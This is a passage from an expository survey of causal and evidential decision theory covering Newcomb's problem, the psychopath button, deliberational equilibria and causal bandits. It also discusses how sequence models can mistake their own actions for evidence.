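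The Evidential Autonomy Thesis is more plausible than the strong thesis. Someone who has failed to give up smoking five times can reasonably set that record aside while she considers whether to stop today. It would be less reasonable for her to buy twenty non-refundable classes without considering how likely she is to attend. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues that the usual objections don't justify a complete ban on self-prediction, although the standards for an ideal agent still carry some weight even for people who expect to fall short of them.

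Joyce's *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007) applies the idea to Jeffrey's doubt that agents in Newcomb problems can see themselves as making free choices. Joyce answers that an agent's beliefs about its immediate options are very closely tied to what causes it to act, so the agent can create new evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation between its acts and the state of the world. He concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and real counterexamples to evidential decision theory.

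This is a much stronger claim than the Evidential Autonomy Thesis. An agent can ignore evidence about *whether* it will take one box and still have evidence about what the box contains *if* it does. The people in the predictor's record also deliberated, and each could make a belief about their choice true by adopting it, yet the predictor was right about 99 per cent of them. Their self-fulfilling beliefs left the correlation between choice and prediction intact, so it isn't clear why the next agent's belief should outweigh it.

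### Freedom as an open question

Fernandes (2016), in *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, explains freedom by what an agent's beliefs leave open. An agent can deliberate only if its beliefs don't settle how it will decide and its decision settles what it will do. An agent that meets both conditions can rationally regard itself as free to decide on different options without believing that its decision is uncaused. Fernandes wants her account to fit a physical world whose laws seem to rule out the freedom to decide.

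Fernandes thinks Joyce's account goes wrong, along with similar ones by David Velleman and Jenann Ismael. All three philosophers hold that agents are free because they are justified in forming beliefs about their acts that the evidence doesn't constrain. Fernandes argues that these accounts face counterexamples and depend on a basic ability to believe things at will. If agents had that ability, it would explain their freedom by itself, and the appeal to justification would be redundant.

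Her account also offers a reason to think that choices aren't evidence about the past. According to Fernandes, taking an umbrella causes a woman called Tamsin to stay dry if and only if her deciding to take it for that purpose would be good grounds for believing that she will stay dry. The same test applies to earlier states, such as having a gene that disposes people to smoke. Following Price, Fernandes argues that deliberation, because it comes before the decision, undermines the decision's value as evidence about the past. On this view, someone who decides not to smoke in order to lack the gene has no new grounds for thinking he lacks it.

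That seems right about genes, but a predictor who foresees decisions regardless of the reasons for them is a harder case. Deciding to take one box to get a million dollars is then excellent evidence that the million is there. By Fernandes's test, the choice would seem to be a cause of what is in the box, unless the agent somehow isn't deliberating properly. Price might welcome this result, since *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) defends a modest subjectivism about causation.

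### When there is no intervention to make

These arguments give an agent a reason to treat its decision as unsettled, but interventionists need much more than that. Meek and Glymour's agent evaluates an option by conditioning on an intervention, a separate event that sets the choice independently of the agent's makeup. Schwarz has two objections, and both depend on what such an event could be.

His first objection is that there may be no such event. If people's makeup fully determines what they choose, and the predictor errs only because she can't observe that makeup perfectly, the agent has no intervention to condition on but must still take one box or two.

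An interventionist can reply that such a choice isn't genuine, but this leaves the agent without advice in a problem it can't tell apart from one in which makeup doesn't fully determine people's choices. The better reply is that the agent should only reason as if it intervened, like the agent in Sjölander's model, because this requires no real event to condition on.

In the second objection, an independent cause exists but is the wrong kind. Suppose a random electromagnetic fluctuation in the arm muscles settled the choice for the 20 people who intervened in the earlier population of a thousand. The interventionist's values for the two options then describe how people fare when a twitch moves their hand one way or the other. The twitch doesn't respond to what they believe or want, so an agent that conditions on it is comparing two accidents it can't control.

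If the intervention must come from the agent's own deliberation, it will draw on the agent's beliefs, desires and habits of thought, which are part of the agent's makeup. The more the intervention reflects them, the harder it is to argue that it is independent of what the predictor examined.

Schwarz originally took these objections as reasons to drop interventions altogether. In a later post, *IDT again*, he reports that a conversation with Stern convinced him that things are not so easy.

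### Partial confidence that one is intervening

In a 2019 paper, Stern argues that Meek and Glymour's advice isn't general enough. It covers agents that regard themselves as intervening and agents that regard themselves as not intervening. But there are different ways of failing to intervene, and an agent can reasonably be unsure whether it is intervening.

The same thousand people show how much this uncertainty could matter. Suppose an agent has some degree of confidence *q* that it is one of those who intervene, and simply averages the values for the two groups. Among the others, everyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000 and everyone who takes both gets $1,000. The averages in dollars are:

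| Confidence that it is intervening | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.50 | 750,000 | 251,000 |
| 0.99 | 505,000 | 496,000 |
| 1.00 | 500,000 | 501,000 |

If the agent's confidence that it is intervening is 0.02, which is the actual share of people who intervene, the averages equal the evidential values. The agent takes both boxes only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that it is intervening. A causal decision theorist can hardly accept this, because the agent's choice does not affect what is in the box, however sure the agent is.

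Stern argues that the most natural extension of Meek and Glymour's framework to uncertain agents fails. He instead proposes a generalisation of his own interventionist decision theory, which weights causal models by the agent's unconditional credences.

### How people actually choose

In *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, the psychologists York Hagmayer and Steven Sloman (2009) tested whether people treat their own choices as interventions. They gave participants problems in which an act was correlated with a desirable outcome, and varied the causal explanation of the correlation. Participants tended to favour the act when it caused the outcome, but much less so when a common cause produced both, as causal decision theory recommends.

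George Quattrone and Amos Tversky (1984), in *Causal Versus Diagnostic Contingencies*, found something closer to evidential reasoning. They asked people to hold an arm in very cold water for as long as they could bear, then again after exercise. In between, they told some participants that people with healthy hearts tolerate the cold for longer after exercise, and told others the reverse. Participants tended to change how long they held out in the direction they had been told indicated a healthy heart, although this couldn't make their hearts healthier. Most denied trying to do this.

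The denials matter because a participant who knew she was holding out to get good news would have little reason to believe the news. How long she lasted would reflect her wish to have a healthy heart, much as the tickle defence predicts. Some participants may also not have been choosing at all, since the cold may have felt less painful if they expected it to be easier to bear.

Neither experiment shows that people think their choices are uncaused. Someone who declines an act because it is only correlated with a good outcome may be using Lewis's formula, or may see that her reasons for acting differ from those that produced the correlation. An evidentialist who accepts the tickle defence would often decline it too. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need an act that still gave participants evidence about the outcome after they had taken account of everything they knew about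 themselves.

Such experiments can refute the claim that nobody *can* deliberate while treating a choice as evidence, since one person who does so is a counterexample. If the claim is only that nobody *should*, that person may just be making a mistake, as people often do with probabilities. Common practice still has some bearing on this second claim, because philosophers on both sides rely on what seems reasonable in particular cases, and defenders of a theory that condemns a very common way of choosing need to explain what is wrong with it.

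## Should an agent use its own inclination as evidence?

According to Joyce's Evidential Autonomy Thesis, a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do. But the same evidence may also bear on how well each option would turn out, and then ignoring it can lead to a worse choice. The clearest case is an agent that notices its *inclination*, the option it is leaning towards before it acts, and can still do something else.

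### The greedy casino

In *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) imagine a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. Whether a gambler is drunk and whether a machine is blinking together determine which machine the gambler naturally picks. The gamblers don't know this, but the casino does. It has fitted the machines with sensors that detect drunkenness, and it sets the chances of winning as follows. Each row describes a quarter of all plays.

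| | Natural pick | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, not blinking | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | M2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, not blinking | M2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | M1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who play the machine they naturally pick win 15 per cent of the time. The law requires machines to pay out at least 30 per cent of the time, so a state inspector recruits players from the floor and pays them to play a machine chosen at random. They win exactly 30 per cent of the time, and the casino passes the inspection. A gambler who always played the machine he *wasn't* about to play would win 45 per cent of the time.

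An agent that considers only the act can't discover this. Both machines have a value of 0.15 if the agent conditions on the act, using the record of ordinary gamblers, and 0.30 if it deletes the arrows into the act, so either way it is indifferent between them.

### Conditioning first and cutting afterwards

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose a rule that they call the *regret decision criterion*. An agent inclined towards x should choose the act *a* that maximises

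E[Y_{X=a} | X = x],

where Y is the payout. This is the payout to expect from playing *a*, given that one is about to play x. The letter X stands both for the inclination and for the final play, which makes the formula look as if it referred to itself. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the difficulty by giving each its own variable. In their graph, the hidden factors have arrows to the inclination and the payout, the inclination has an arrow to the final play, and the final play has an arrow to the payout. The quantity to maximise is then

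E[Y | do(a), x] = Σ E[Y | a, u] P(u | x),

summing over the states u of the hidden factors. The agent conditions on its inclination first, which changes the probabilities of the hidden states. It then cuts the arrow into its final play, so the play itself doesn't change them any further.

A gambler leaning towards M1 must be sober with no machine blinking, or drunk with one blinking, and these are equally likely. The values are therefore

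M1: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15

M2: 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.45

and the gambler should play M2. The same calculation sends a gambler who is leaning towards M2 to M1.

Causal decision theorists already treat ordinary observations this way, and the inclination is one more observation. Pearl can accept this without giving up his rhyme about acts and evidence, because the evidence here is a state that precedes the act. An evidential agent that notices its inclination gets the same figures, much as in the tickle defence, since the final play reveals nothing more about the hidden factors once the inclination is known. So the casino case doesn't favour either theory. It is an objection to any agent, causal or evidential, that could notice its inclination but leaves it out of the calculation.

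The gambler doesn't even need to know what the hidden factors are. Players whom the inspector sends to M2 win 30 per cent of the time. Half of them were leaning towards M2 anyway, and the record of ordinary play shows that such people win 15 per cent of the time. If *z* is the rate among the other half, then

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × *z*,

so *z* is 0.45. Two sets of data that each make the machines look identical show, when combined, that gamblers should switch.

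In a second example from the same paper, people who naturally pick M1 win 40 per cent of the time and people who naturally pick M2 win 15 per cent, but in a randomised trial M2 does slightly better, by 37.5 to 35 per cent. Conditioning on the act therefore favours M1, while the plain cut favours M2. The underlying table shows that people leaning towards M1 would win 60 per cent of the time on M2, and people leaning towards M2 would win 30 per cent of the time on M1. Again everyone should switch, and a gambler who does so wins 45 per cent of the time, which is more than someone would win by always playing the same machine.

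### Tests and extensions of the rule

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl simulated the casino with versions of Thompson sampling, a standard learning method that picks each option with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one, given the results so far. They ran 1,000 plays at a time and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. They measured *regret*, which is how much less a player wins than someone who can see the hidden factors.

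| | First casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the inclination | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Treats the inclination as an observation | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Also starts from the record of ordinary play | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The 150 in the first row is about what a player would lose by choosing at random, since 0.45 − 0.30 is 0.15 per play. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a method that ignores the inclination keeps losing at a constant rate, so more plays wouldn't help. Most of the improvement comes from observing the inclination at all, and the more elaborate method adds comparatively little. The simulations can't show how often real inclinations carry such information, because the researchers built the connection in.

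With more than two options, the simple algebra no longer works and "play against your inclination" no longer picks out a single machine. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, consider a casino with four machines. Following one's inclination wins 20 per cent of the time and playing at random wins 40 per cent, but for each inclination one machine wins 60 per cent of the time. To find that machine, they interrupt the agent just before it acts, record what it was about to do, and assign it a machine at random. The resulting data, which might seem impossible to collect, show how people who were going to play one machine would have done on another. A method that combined these data with the inspector's trial and the record of ordinary play had a regret of 42.23 over 3,000 plays, compared with 65.04 for the 2015 method.

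Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove that the best policy that uses the inclination never does worse than the best policy that ignores it, because an agent that can see its inclination can always disregard it. The two policies do equally well if no hidden factor influences both the inclination and the payout. They also extend the rule to sequences of decisions. Their example is a stock-control system that sees what a shop's manager is about to order. In their model, the system's expected reward in each period is 0.9 if it does the opposite of what the manager intended and 0.1 if it does the same, whatever the current stock. The system should therefore overrule the manager every time, but it still needs her because it uses her intended order as evidence.

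Overruling people is not always an option. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that in a clinic it is often impossible or unethical to override what a patient or doctor has decided. The method it proposes instead learns from whether patients comply with the treatment they are assigned, which also gives a partial view of the hidden differences between them. This objection matters less for an agent that is overriding only itself. Such an agent has another problem, which is that its inclinations must go on arising in the same way once it has learned to override them. A gambler who knows that he always switches may stop leaning towards the machine he would once have picked, and then his inclination no longer shows whether he is drunk. (Inclinations can also shift in the course of a single deliberation.)

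### Mistaking one's own act for evidence

Gamblers in the casino lose money by ignoring evidence about themselves. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes the opposite error, in which a system treats its own act as evidence of something that did not influence that act. The paper is about sequence models, such as language models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it.

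In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. From these records, the model can correctly infer that the prize is in whichever box the expert opens. Now suppose that the model has to open a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of one half and picks one at random. If it then conditions on its own pick as it would on the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in whichever box it picked. If it treats the pick as an intervention, the probability correctly stays at one half.

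The formulas for the two updates differ by a single factor. Let θ be the hidden fact, *a* the act and *o* what the agent observes afterwards:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to". The intervention removes the factor P(a | θ), which describes how the *expert* would respond to the hidden fact. The agent can still learn from what happens after it acts.

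A second example shows how much harm the extra factor can do. A gambling machine has five arms, each equally likely to be the best. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Suppose that a model trained on this expert, but ignorant of which arm is best, happens to pull arm 3. Its probability that arm 3 is the best should start at 0.20 and then change as follows:

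| | Treats its pull as evidence | Treats its pull as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 pays out | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Arm 3 pays nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |

In the bottom row, a model that counts its own pull as evidence grows *more* confident in arm 3 after losing on it. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, and a loss is three times as likely if it isn't. Each losing pull therefore doubles the odds on arm 3 against any other arm, and a long enough run of losses would make the model almost certain that arm 3 is the best.

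Ortega and colleagues report three runs of twenty pulls for each method. Two of the three models that conditioned on their own pulls settled on a wrong arm. One of those two pulled the same bad arm nineteen times and won on five of its twenty pulls. The three models that treated their pulls as interventions tried more arms early on and ended up mostly pulling the best one. Six runs are only an illustration, but the table shows why they came out this way.

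A language model's acts are the words it produces. People wrote most of its training text, and they usually knew things that the text doesn't state. If a waiter wrote a sentence naming today's lunch menu, the sentence is good evidence of what is on the menu, but it is no evidence if the model guessed it. A model that treats the two alike may treat its guess as fact and build on it. Ortega and colleagues add that this error does little harm when the conversation already reveals whatever the writers knew. Likewise, an agent that has seen inside the boxes gets the same answer from either formula.

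Their remedy is to train the model on its own acts. The model chooses an act, an expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what he would have done, and the training penalises the model if it gave the expert's act a low probability. The expert must be present during training, because once the model opens a different box from the one the expert opened, a recording no longer shows what happens next. In 2021 they regarded learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

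Recent experiments show that a language model's own text can strongly influence what it does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's reasoning and added a sentence saying that, on a second look at the grid, its second-favourite action was correct. The model then had to act at once. It switched to the suggested action every time when it had previously given its favourite a probability below 0.7, and still switched in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. Comparisons with a neutral sentence and a supportive one indicated that the switches were mainly due to the sentence's content.

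This doesn't directly test what Ortega and colleagues describe. The added sentence reported a check, and trusting one's own report of a check is often sensible. But no check had taken place, so the model changed its action without any new information about the grid.

### When an agent's act is evidence about itself

An evidentialist can avoid the error in the prize example without the cut, which the example seems to support. The no-exception argument for one-boxing assumed that the agent knew of nothing that set it apart from the people in the predictor's record. A model that opens a box without being told where the prize is does differ from the expert, whose choices were informative because the expert knew the location. The model therefore makes a mistake if it applies the expert's frequencies to itself. If it conditions on having picked blindly as well as on its pick, the probability of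 finding the prize is one half.

An agent that learned only from its own blind picks would soon discover this, since it would find the prize about half the time. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) argues more generally that when an agent learns by interacting directly with its environment, the conditional probabilities it estimates are also causal. This seems to hold only if nothing hidden influences which act the agent takes. For example, a casino gambler who followed his inclinations and kept careful records would find that he won 15 per cent of the time on each machine, although an intervention to play either would win 30 per cent of the time.

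*Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (Ortega, 2015) had earlier argued that anyone who both acts and observes must distinguish actions from observations, because they call for different changes of belief. *Shaking the foundations* states this as a general rule that one can learn from the effects of one's actions but not from the actions themselves. Everitt and Hutter are among its co-authors, yet the agents they had described with Leike do learn from their own past actions, even when they follow causal decision theory. For example, having smoked yesterday raised the smoker's probability of having the lesion.

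The two proposals address different situations. Everitt and colleagues study an agent that is part of the world it models. Its model includes a hidden state, which contains facts about the agent itself, and the probability of each of its actions given that state. The parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats influences whether the agent pets the kitten, so having petted one yesterday is evidence of the parasite. The location of the prize influenced only the expert, so the agent's own act is not evidence of the location. Whether an agent should learn from its own past act therefore depends on whether the hidden fact could have influenced that act, and an agent that applied either rule everywhere would sometimes draw the wrong conclusion.

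In Everitt and colleagues' framework, an agent's model of itself can't be entirely accurate. The model must give every available action a nonzero probability, because otherwise the agent couldn't consider an action by conditioning on it. But they also assume that the agent follows a fixed policy, which determines what it will do. They accept this mismatch because they are interested in problems that come from planning rather than from bad models.

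### A predictor who foresees the override

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl's rule works in the casino because the hidden factors influence the gambler's final play only through his inclination. Once he has taken the inclination into account, his final play gives no further information about those factors. Stern's predictor violates this condition because it also foresees whether people will act on their inclination.

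Suppose that a thousand people face Newcomb's problem and notice which way they are leaning. Half lean towards one box and half towards both, and a fifth of each group override their leaning. The predictor is right about 99 per cent of the final choices, among those who follow their leaning and those who don't. Of the 500 who lean towards one box, 400 take one box and 396 of these find it full, while 100 take both and only one of these finds it full. The rule gives these values in dollars:

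| | Opaque box is full | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean towards one box | 397 of 500 | 794,000 | 795,000 |
| Lean towards both | 103 of 500 | 206,000 | 207,000 |

Noticing its inclination greatly changes how likely the agent thinks it is that the million is there, but the rule recommends taking both boxes either way. Yet within each group, one-boxers still average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000.

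The agent could also notice whether it feels inclined to override its first inclination, and condition on that too. This would help against a predictor who had foreseen only those two inclinations. But a predictor who tracks the final act has also foreseen how the agent responds to what it notices, and at some point the agent must act without observing anything more about itself. Its act is then still correlated with the contents of the box, and the causal and evidential theories disagree about whether the agent should take that correlation into account.

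## Choices that become worse as the agent leans towards them

The gambler in the casino can act on his inclination because it stays the same while he calculates. In other problems, the more the agent leans towards an act, the more reason it has to think the act will turn out badly.

### The psychopath button

*Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005) gives the best-known example, which David Braddon-Mitchell suggested to Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He thinks the world would be much better without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press such a button. He would far rather live among psychopaths than die. Pressing the button wouldn't make him a psychopath, since he either is one already or isn't.

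Suppose pressing is worth +10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and refraining is worth 0. Suppose also that 95 per cent of people who press are psychopaths, compared with 5 per cent of those who refrain. The evidential value of pressing is then 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5, so an evidential agent refrains.

A causal agent uses its present probability of being a psychopath, which depends on how likely it thinks it is to press. If *q* is the probability that it will press, then

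P(psychopath) = 0.95*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*) = 0.05 + 0.9*q*

value of pressing = 10 − 110 × P(psychopath) = 4.5 − 99*q*

| Probability of pressing | Probability of being a psychopath | Causal value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | +4.5 |
| 1/22 | 1/11 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −94.5 |

An agent that is sure it will refrain therefore finds that it should press, and one that is sure it will press finds that it should refrain. The two options tie when the probability of pressing is 1/22.

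The cut keeps the probability of the agent's makeup at whatever the agent assigns when doing the calculation, but it doesn't specify when to do the calculation. This didn't affect the verdict in Newcomb's problem or the smoking lesion case, where one act was better whatever the probability. Here, two agents with the same conditional probabilities can get opposite advice because one of them did the calculation earlier. Lewis's formula has the same difficulty, since it also uses present credences.

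Egan thinks it is plainly irrational for Paul to press, because anyone who presses can confidently expect a worse result than if they refrained. He traces the problem to the way causal decision theory holds fixed the agent's initial view of what depends on what. He compares Paul to someone who learns from a trustworthy oracle that a rabid dog will bite them. In Egan's view, that person should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes, not poison the neighbours' dogs. Egan considers the problem fatal to causal decision theory, but he also rejects evidential decision theory because of the smoking lesion, and he says he wishes he had another theory to offer.

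The counterexample covers fewer cases than it seems to. On these figures, the theory tells Paul to press only if he is more than 95 per cent sure that he won't. Schwarz points out in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* that if pressing were rational and Paul knew that he was rational, he would know that he was going to press, and he could hardly remain confident that he wasn't a psychopath. So he can be in the situation Egan describes only if he expects to act irrationally, and Schwarz doubts that the norms of ideal rationality apply straightforwardly to someone like that.

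### Ratifiability and Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper had described a symmetric case in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death has predicted where he will be tomorrow and will be waiting for him there. He can stay or travel to Aleppo. If he decides to stay, he has reason to think Death will be in Damascus and he would be safe in Aleppo. If he decides to go, he has the same reason to wish he were staying. Neither of his options has a fixed value, whereas Paul has one that is always worth zero.

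An agent that ignores its own decision in such a case can lose money. The wiki article *Death in Damascus* adds the option of buying, for $1, a ticket that pays $11 if the agent survives. If the agent thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, it values the ticket at $5.50 and buys it. Once it has chosen a city, it expects to die there and thinks the ticket is worthless, so it sells the ticket back for one cent.

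Jeffrey's idea of *ratifiability* was an early attempt to take the agent's decision into account. An option is ratifiable if, supposing the agent has finally decided on it, no other option looks better. Jeffrey separates deciding from doing, so the agent can suppose that it has decided on one act and ask how it would do if it performed another. In Newcomb's problem, the decision to take both boxes passes this test, but the decision to take one box fails because taking both would still pay $1,000 more.

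Paul has no ratifiable option in the psychopath button case. If he has decided to press, refraining is better by 94.5, and if he has decided to refrain, pressing is better by 4.5. Neither city is ratifiable in Death in Damascus either. In these cases the agent can use ratifiability to see what is wrong with each option, but not to choose between them.

### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Brian Skyrms developed a model in which the agent's probabilities for its own acts change gradually as it deliberates. Arntzenius (2007, *No Regrets*) and Joyce (2012) both drew on it to revise causal decision theory. Arntzenius calls his version *deliberational causal decision theory*.

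He starts from a maxim, taken from an Edith Piaf song, that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. Evidential agents violate the maxim in Newcomb's problem, because they prefer to take one box although they know that, whatever they saw if they could look inside it, they would prefer to have taken both. Causal agents obey the maxim there but violate it in the button case, because they will regret either decision as soon as they make it.

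To avoid this, the agent deliberates in small steps:

1. It starts with some probability of pressing, and the corresponding probability of being a psychopath.
2. It calculates the causal value of each act from these probabilities.
3. It becomes slightly more confident that it will perform the better act.
4. It adjusts its probability of being a psychopath to match.
5. It repeats the calculation until nothing changes.

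Suppose the probability of pressing changes each round by 0.005 for every unit of difference in value between the two acts. An agent that starts at 0.5 then moves to 0.275, 0.161, 0.104 and 0.075, approaching 1/22, or about 0.045. An agent that starts out sure it will refrain approaches the same point from below, through 0.023, 0.034 and 0.040. At 1/22 the two acts have equal value, so the agent has no reason to change the probability further.

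The agent therefore takes account of evidence about its own makeup before each cut, and the cut applies only to the act under consideration. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl recommend the same order for the gambler, but here the agent's inclination changes in response to the result. The method assumes that a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to its own options, which Levi and Spohn deny.

An equilibrium nearly always exists. Arntzenius appeals to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous rule for revising probabilities over finitely many acts and states leaves at least one set of probabilities unchanged. If there are several equilibria, he says an ideally rational agent will be in the one with the highest utility. He also reports Skyrms's result that the equilibria of players' deliberations are exactly the Nash equilibria of their game, in which no player could gain by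 changing strategy alone. The result assumes that all the players start with the same expectations, treat one another's acts as uncorrelated and know one another's rules for revising probabilities.

Joyce's reason for the revision is that a fully rational choice requires all the information available to the agent, including what it learns by deliberating. On this view, the +4.5 for pressing is correctly calculated, but from incomplete evidence. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, notes that Armendt's later version of the theory relaxes the requirement and lets an agent stop deliberating early if it must.

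### Is it acceptable to press?

In equilibrium, pressing and refraining have the same value, so neither is a mistake under the theory. Arntzenius accepts that his theory applies only to the agent's credences about what it will do, not to which acts are rational, and he admits that this is odd. The natural alternative is to say that the agent leaves the choice to a chance device set to 1/22, but people rarely have one, and if Paul did, setting it would be an additional option, which would make this a different problem. Schwarz suggests instead that some process below the level of reasoning breaks the tie. On this view, the agent has full control over how undecided it is, but only probabilistic control over what its hand does.

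Ahmed objects that someone who is indifferent between two acts, yet confident of performing one of them, seems to have given up being an agent. Schwarz answers with the example of a donkey that likes two stacks of hay equally and settles on one of them. The donkey can be confident that it will eat from that stack and still be indifferent, so confidence and indifference are compatible. But unlike the donkey, Paul would stop being indifferent if he made up his mind completely.

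The permission to press is more troubling when one counts what happens to people who use it. Suppose that 2,200 people reach the equilibrium and the original percentages still hold:

| | Psychopaths | Others | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 95 | 5 | −9,450 |
| Refrain | 105 | 1,995 | 0 |

One person in eleven is a psychopath, as the agents believed, and on that basis each agent valued pressing at zero. But 95 of the 100 who press are psychopaths, and they die. By being undecided, these people lose an average of 4.3 each, whereas they would have lost nothing if they had all refrained. Deliberation has changed the agents' probabilities, but pressing is still correlated with being a psychopath. A critic who thinks that causal agents use the wrong numbers in Newcomb's problem will say that they do so here too.

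Some philosophers would let the agent press without any deliberation of this kind. Williamson (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths*, argues that the case against pressing relies too heavily on intuition, and that anyone prepared to take both boxes can already justify pressing. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite side, arguing that if Newcomb cases don't already refute causal decision theory, Egan's don't either, and that they add nothing to whatever case exists against it. This is a fair challenge to Egan, who rejects evidential reasoning about the smoking lesion but uses something very like it when he says what Paul should expect. The new feature of the button case is its instability, which arises whether or not one shares the intuition that Paul shouldn't press.

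Other philosophers want a theory that respects the intuition. *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem* (Wedgwood) proposes a theory that stays as close as possible to causal decision theory while accommodating Egan's cases. *Risk averse Causalists arent so easily frustrated* (Solomon) makes a less drastic suggestion, that risk aversion may make the button case less of a problem. One way to model a cautious agent is to start from the worst outcome and discount the chance of doing better, for example by squaring it. For an agent that is sure it will refrain, pressing is then worth −100 + 0.95² × 110, or about −0.7, instead of +4.5, so the agent can decide to refrain and stick to that decision. But this result depends on the numbers, and risk aversion can't help in Death in Damascus, where both options carry the same risks.

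### An argument with two buttons

Ahmed also argues that causal decision theory is committed to pressing, whatever its defenders say about deliberation. He compares Paul's button, A, with a button B that does the same thing, except that pressing B is no evidence of being a psychopath and carries a fee of 1.

- If the choice is between B and doing nothing, and Paul's probability of being a psychopath is 0.05, pressing B is worth 3.5, so he should press it.
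- If he must press either A or B, pressing A is better by 1 whether he is a psychopath or not.
- A is therefore better than B, B is better than nothing, and so A must be better than nothing.

Schwarz replies that the value of pressing A depends on which options Paul has. If Paul has to press one of the buttons and follows causal decision theory, he becomes sure that he will press A, and so nearly sure that he is a psychopath. A is then worth −94.5 to him and B −95.5. When he can also do nothing, he ends up undecided, and A is worth 0. The argument works only if his beliefs about himself stay the same when his options change.

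This reply seems right, because what people can expect themselves to do depends on whether something better is available. But it means a causalist can't rank two acts once and use that ranking in every choice. Schwarz also finds the forced choice peculiar, because all psychopaths will die either way and the only question is whether to pay the fee. Refusing to pay could be evidence of psychopathy only if psychopaths tended to be causal decision theorists.

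### Does the correlation survive deliberation?

In the population of 2,200, people's acts were still evidence of their makeup when they stopped deliberating. Jeffrey and Eells expected self-knowledge to remove the correlation between act and makeup by the end of deliberation, as in the tickle defence. Huttegger treats this as a claim about the process of deliberation and asks where that process leads, using the example of an evidential agent in Newcomb's problem.

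Skyrms found that deliberation might not lead to two-boxing. He assumed that the correlation between act and prediction fades as the agent becomes certain what it will do. An agent that leans towards taking one box grows more confident that it will do so, until the correlation is so weak that taking both looks better. The agent then leans back slightly towards taking both, the correlation returns, and the agent settles just short of certainty. Skyrms describes this agent as almost sure about taking one box "but never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

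Huttegger thinks the agent stops deliberating too soon. As long as its act is evidence about what is in the box, it has more to learn about itself, even if its options are momentarily equal in value. He therefore lets the correlation between the act and the box's contents keep shrinking, however certain the agent is. The agent may lean towards one box at first, but it eventually becomes certain that it will take both, as a causal agent would.

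With the usual payoffs, the agent reverses direction only once the correlation is so small that the probability of the opaque box being full differs by less than 0.1 percentage points between the two acts. In Huttegger's example, the difference starts at 80 percentage points. He concedes that it may not shrink enough if the agent believes that the predictor knows more about the agent's way of choosing than the agent does. He says that such an agent does not regard itself as acting with *integrity*, because it thinks that something other than its beliefs, desires and decision rule influences its choice. But he allows that this belief is not obviously irrational, and someone who has read the predictor's record may have good reason to hold it.

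If the correlations faded, the two theories would agree about the button too, but what they agreed on would depend on how likely Paul thinks he is to be a psychopath. Suppose he comes to think this probability is the same whether he presses or refrains. On both theories, he should then press if it is below 1/11 and refrain if it is above. In Newcomb's problem, it doesn't matter where the two probabilities meet, because taking both boxes is better anyway. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) discusses Huttegger's model in connection with the unstable case.

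### Agents that cannot stay undecided

Deliberational causal decision theory needs an agent that can be partly inclined towards an act and notice that it is. An agent that can only be sure it will press or sure it will refrain never finishes deliberating. When it is sure it will refrain, pressing is worth 4.5, so it switches to pressing. Pressing is then worth −94.5, so it switches back. An agent with intermediate inclinations can also fail to settle if it revises them too sharply. With the rule used above, any step larger than about 0.02 per unit of value makes it overshoot the equilibrium by more each time.

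Arntzenius would say that the steps are only a "crutch" for seeing that an equilibrium exists, and that an ideally rational agent is in equilibrium from the start. That doesn't help an agent that can't be in equilibrium. Schwarz allows that one can perhaps imagine an agent that learns what it will do only by watching itself act. Such an agent has only its original calculation, and the result depends on what it happened to believe about itself beforehand. The same is true of somebody who has to choose before she has time to reconsider. If she began by assuming that she would refrain, and Armendt's rule lets her stop deliberating after one calculation, she presses.

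### Dicing with Death

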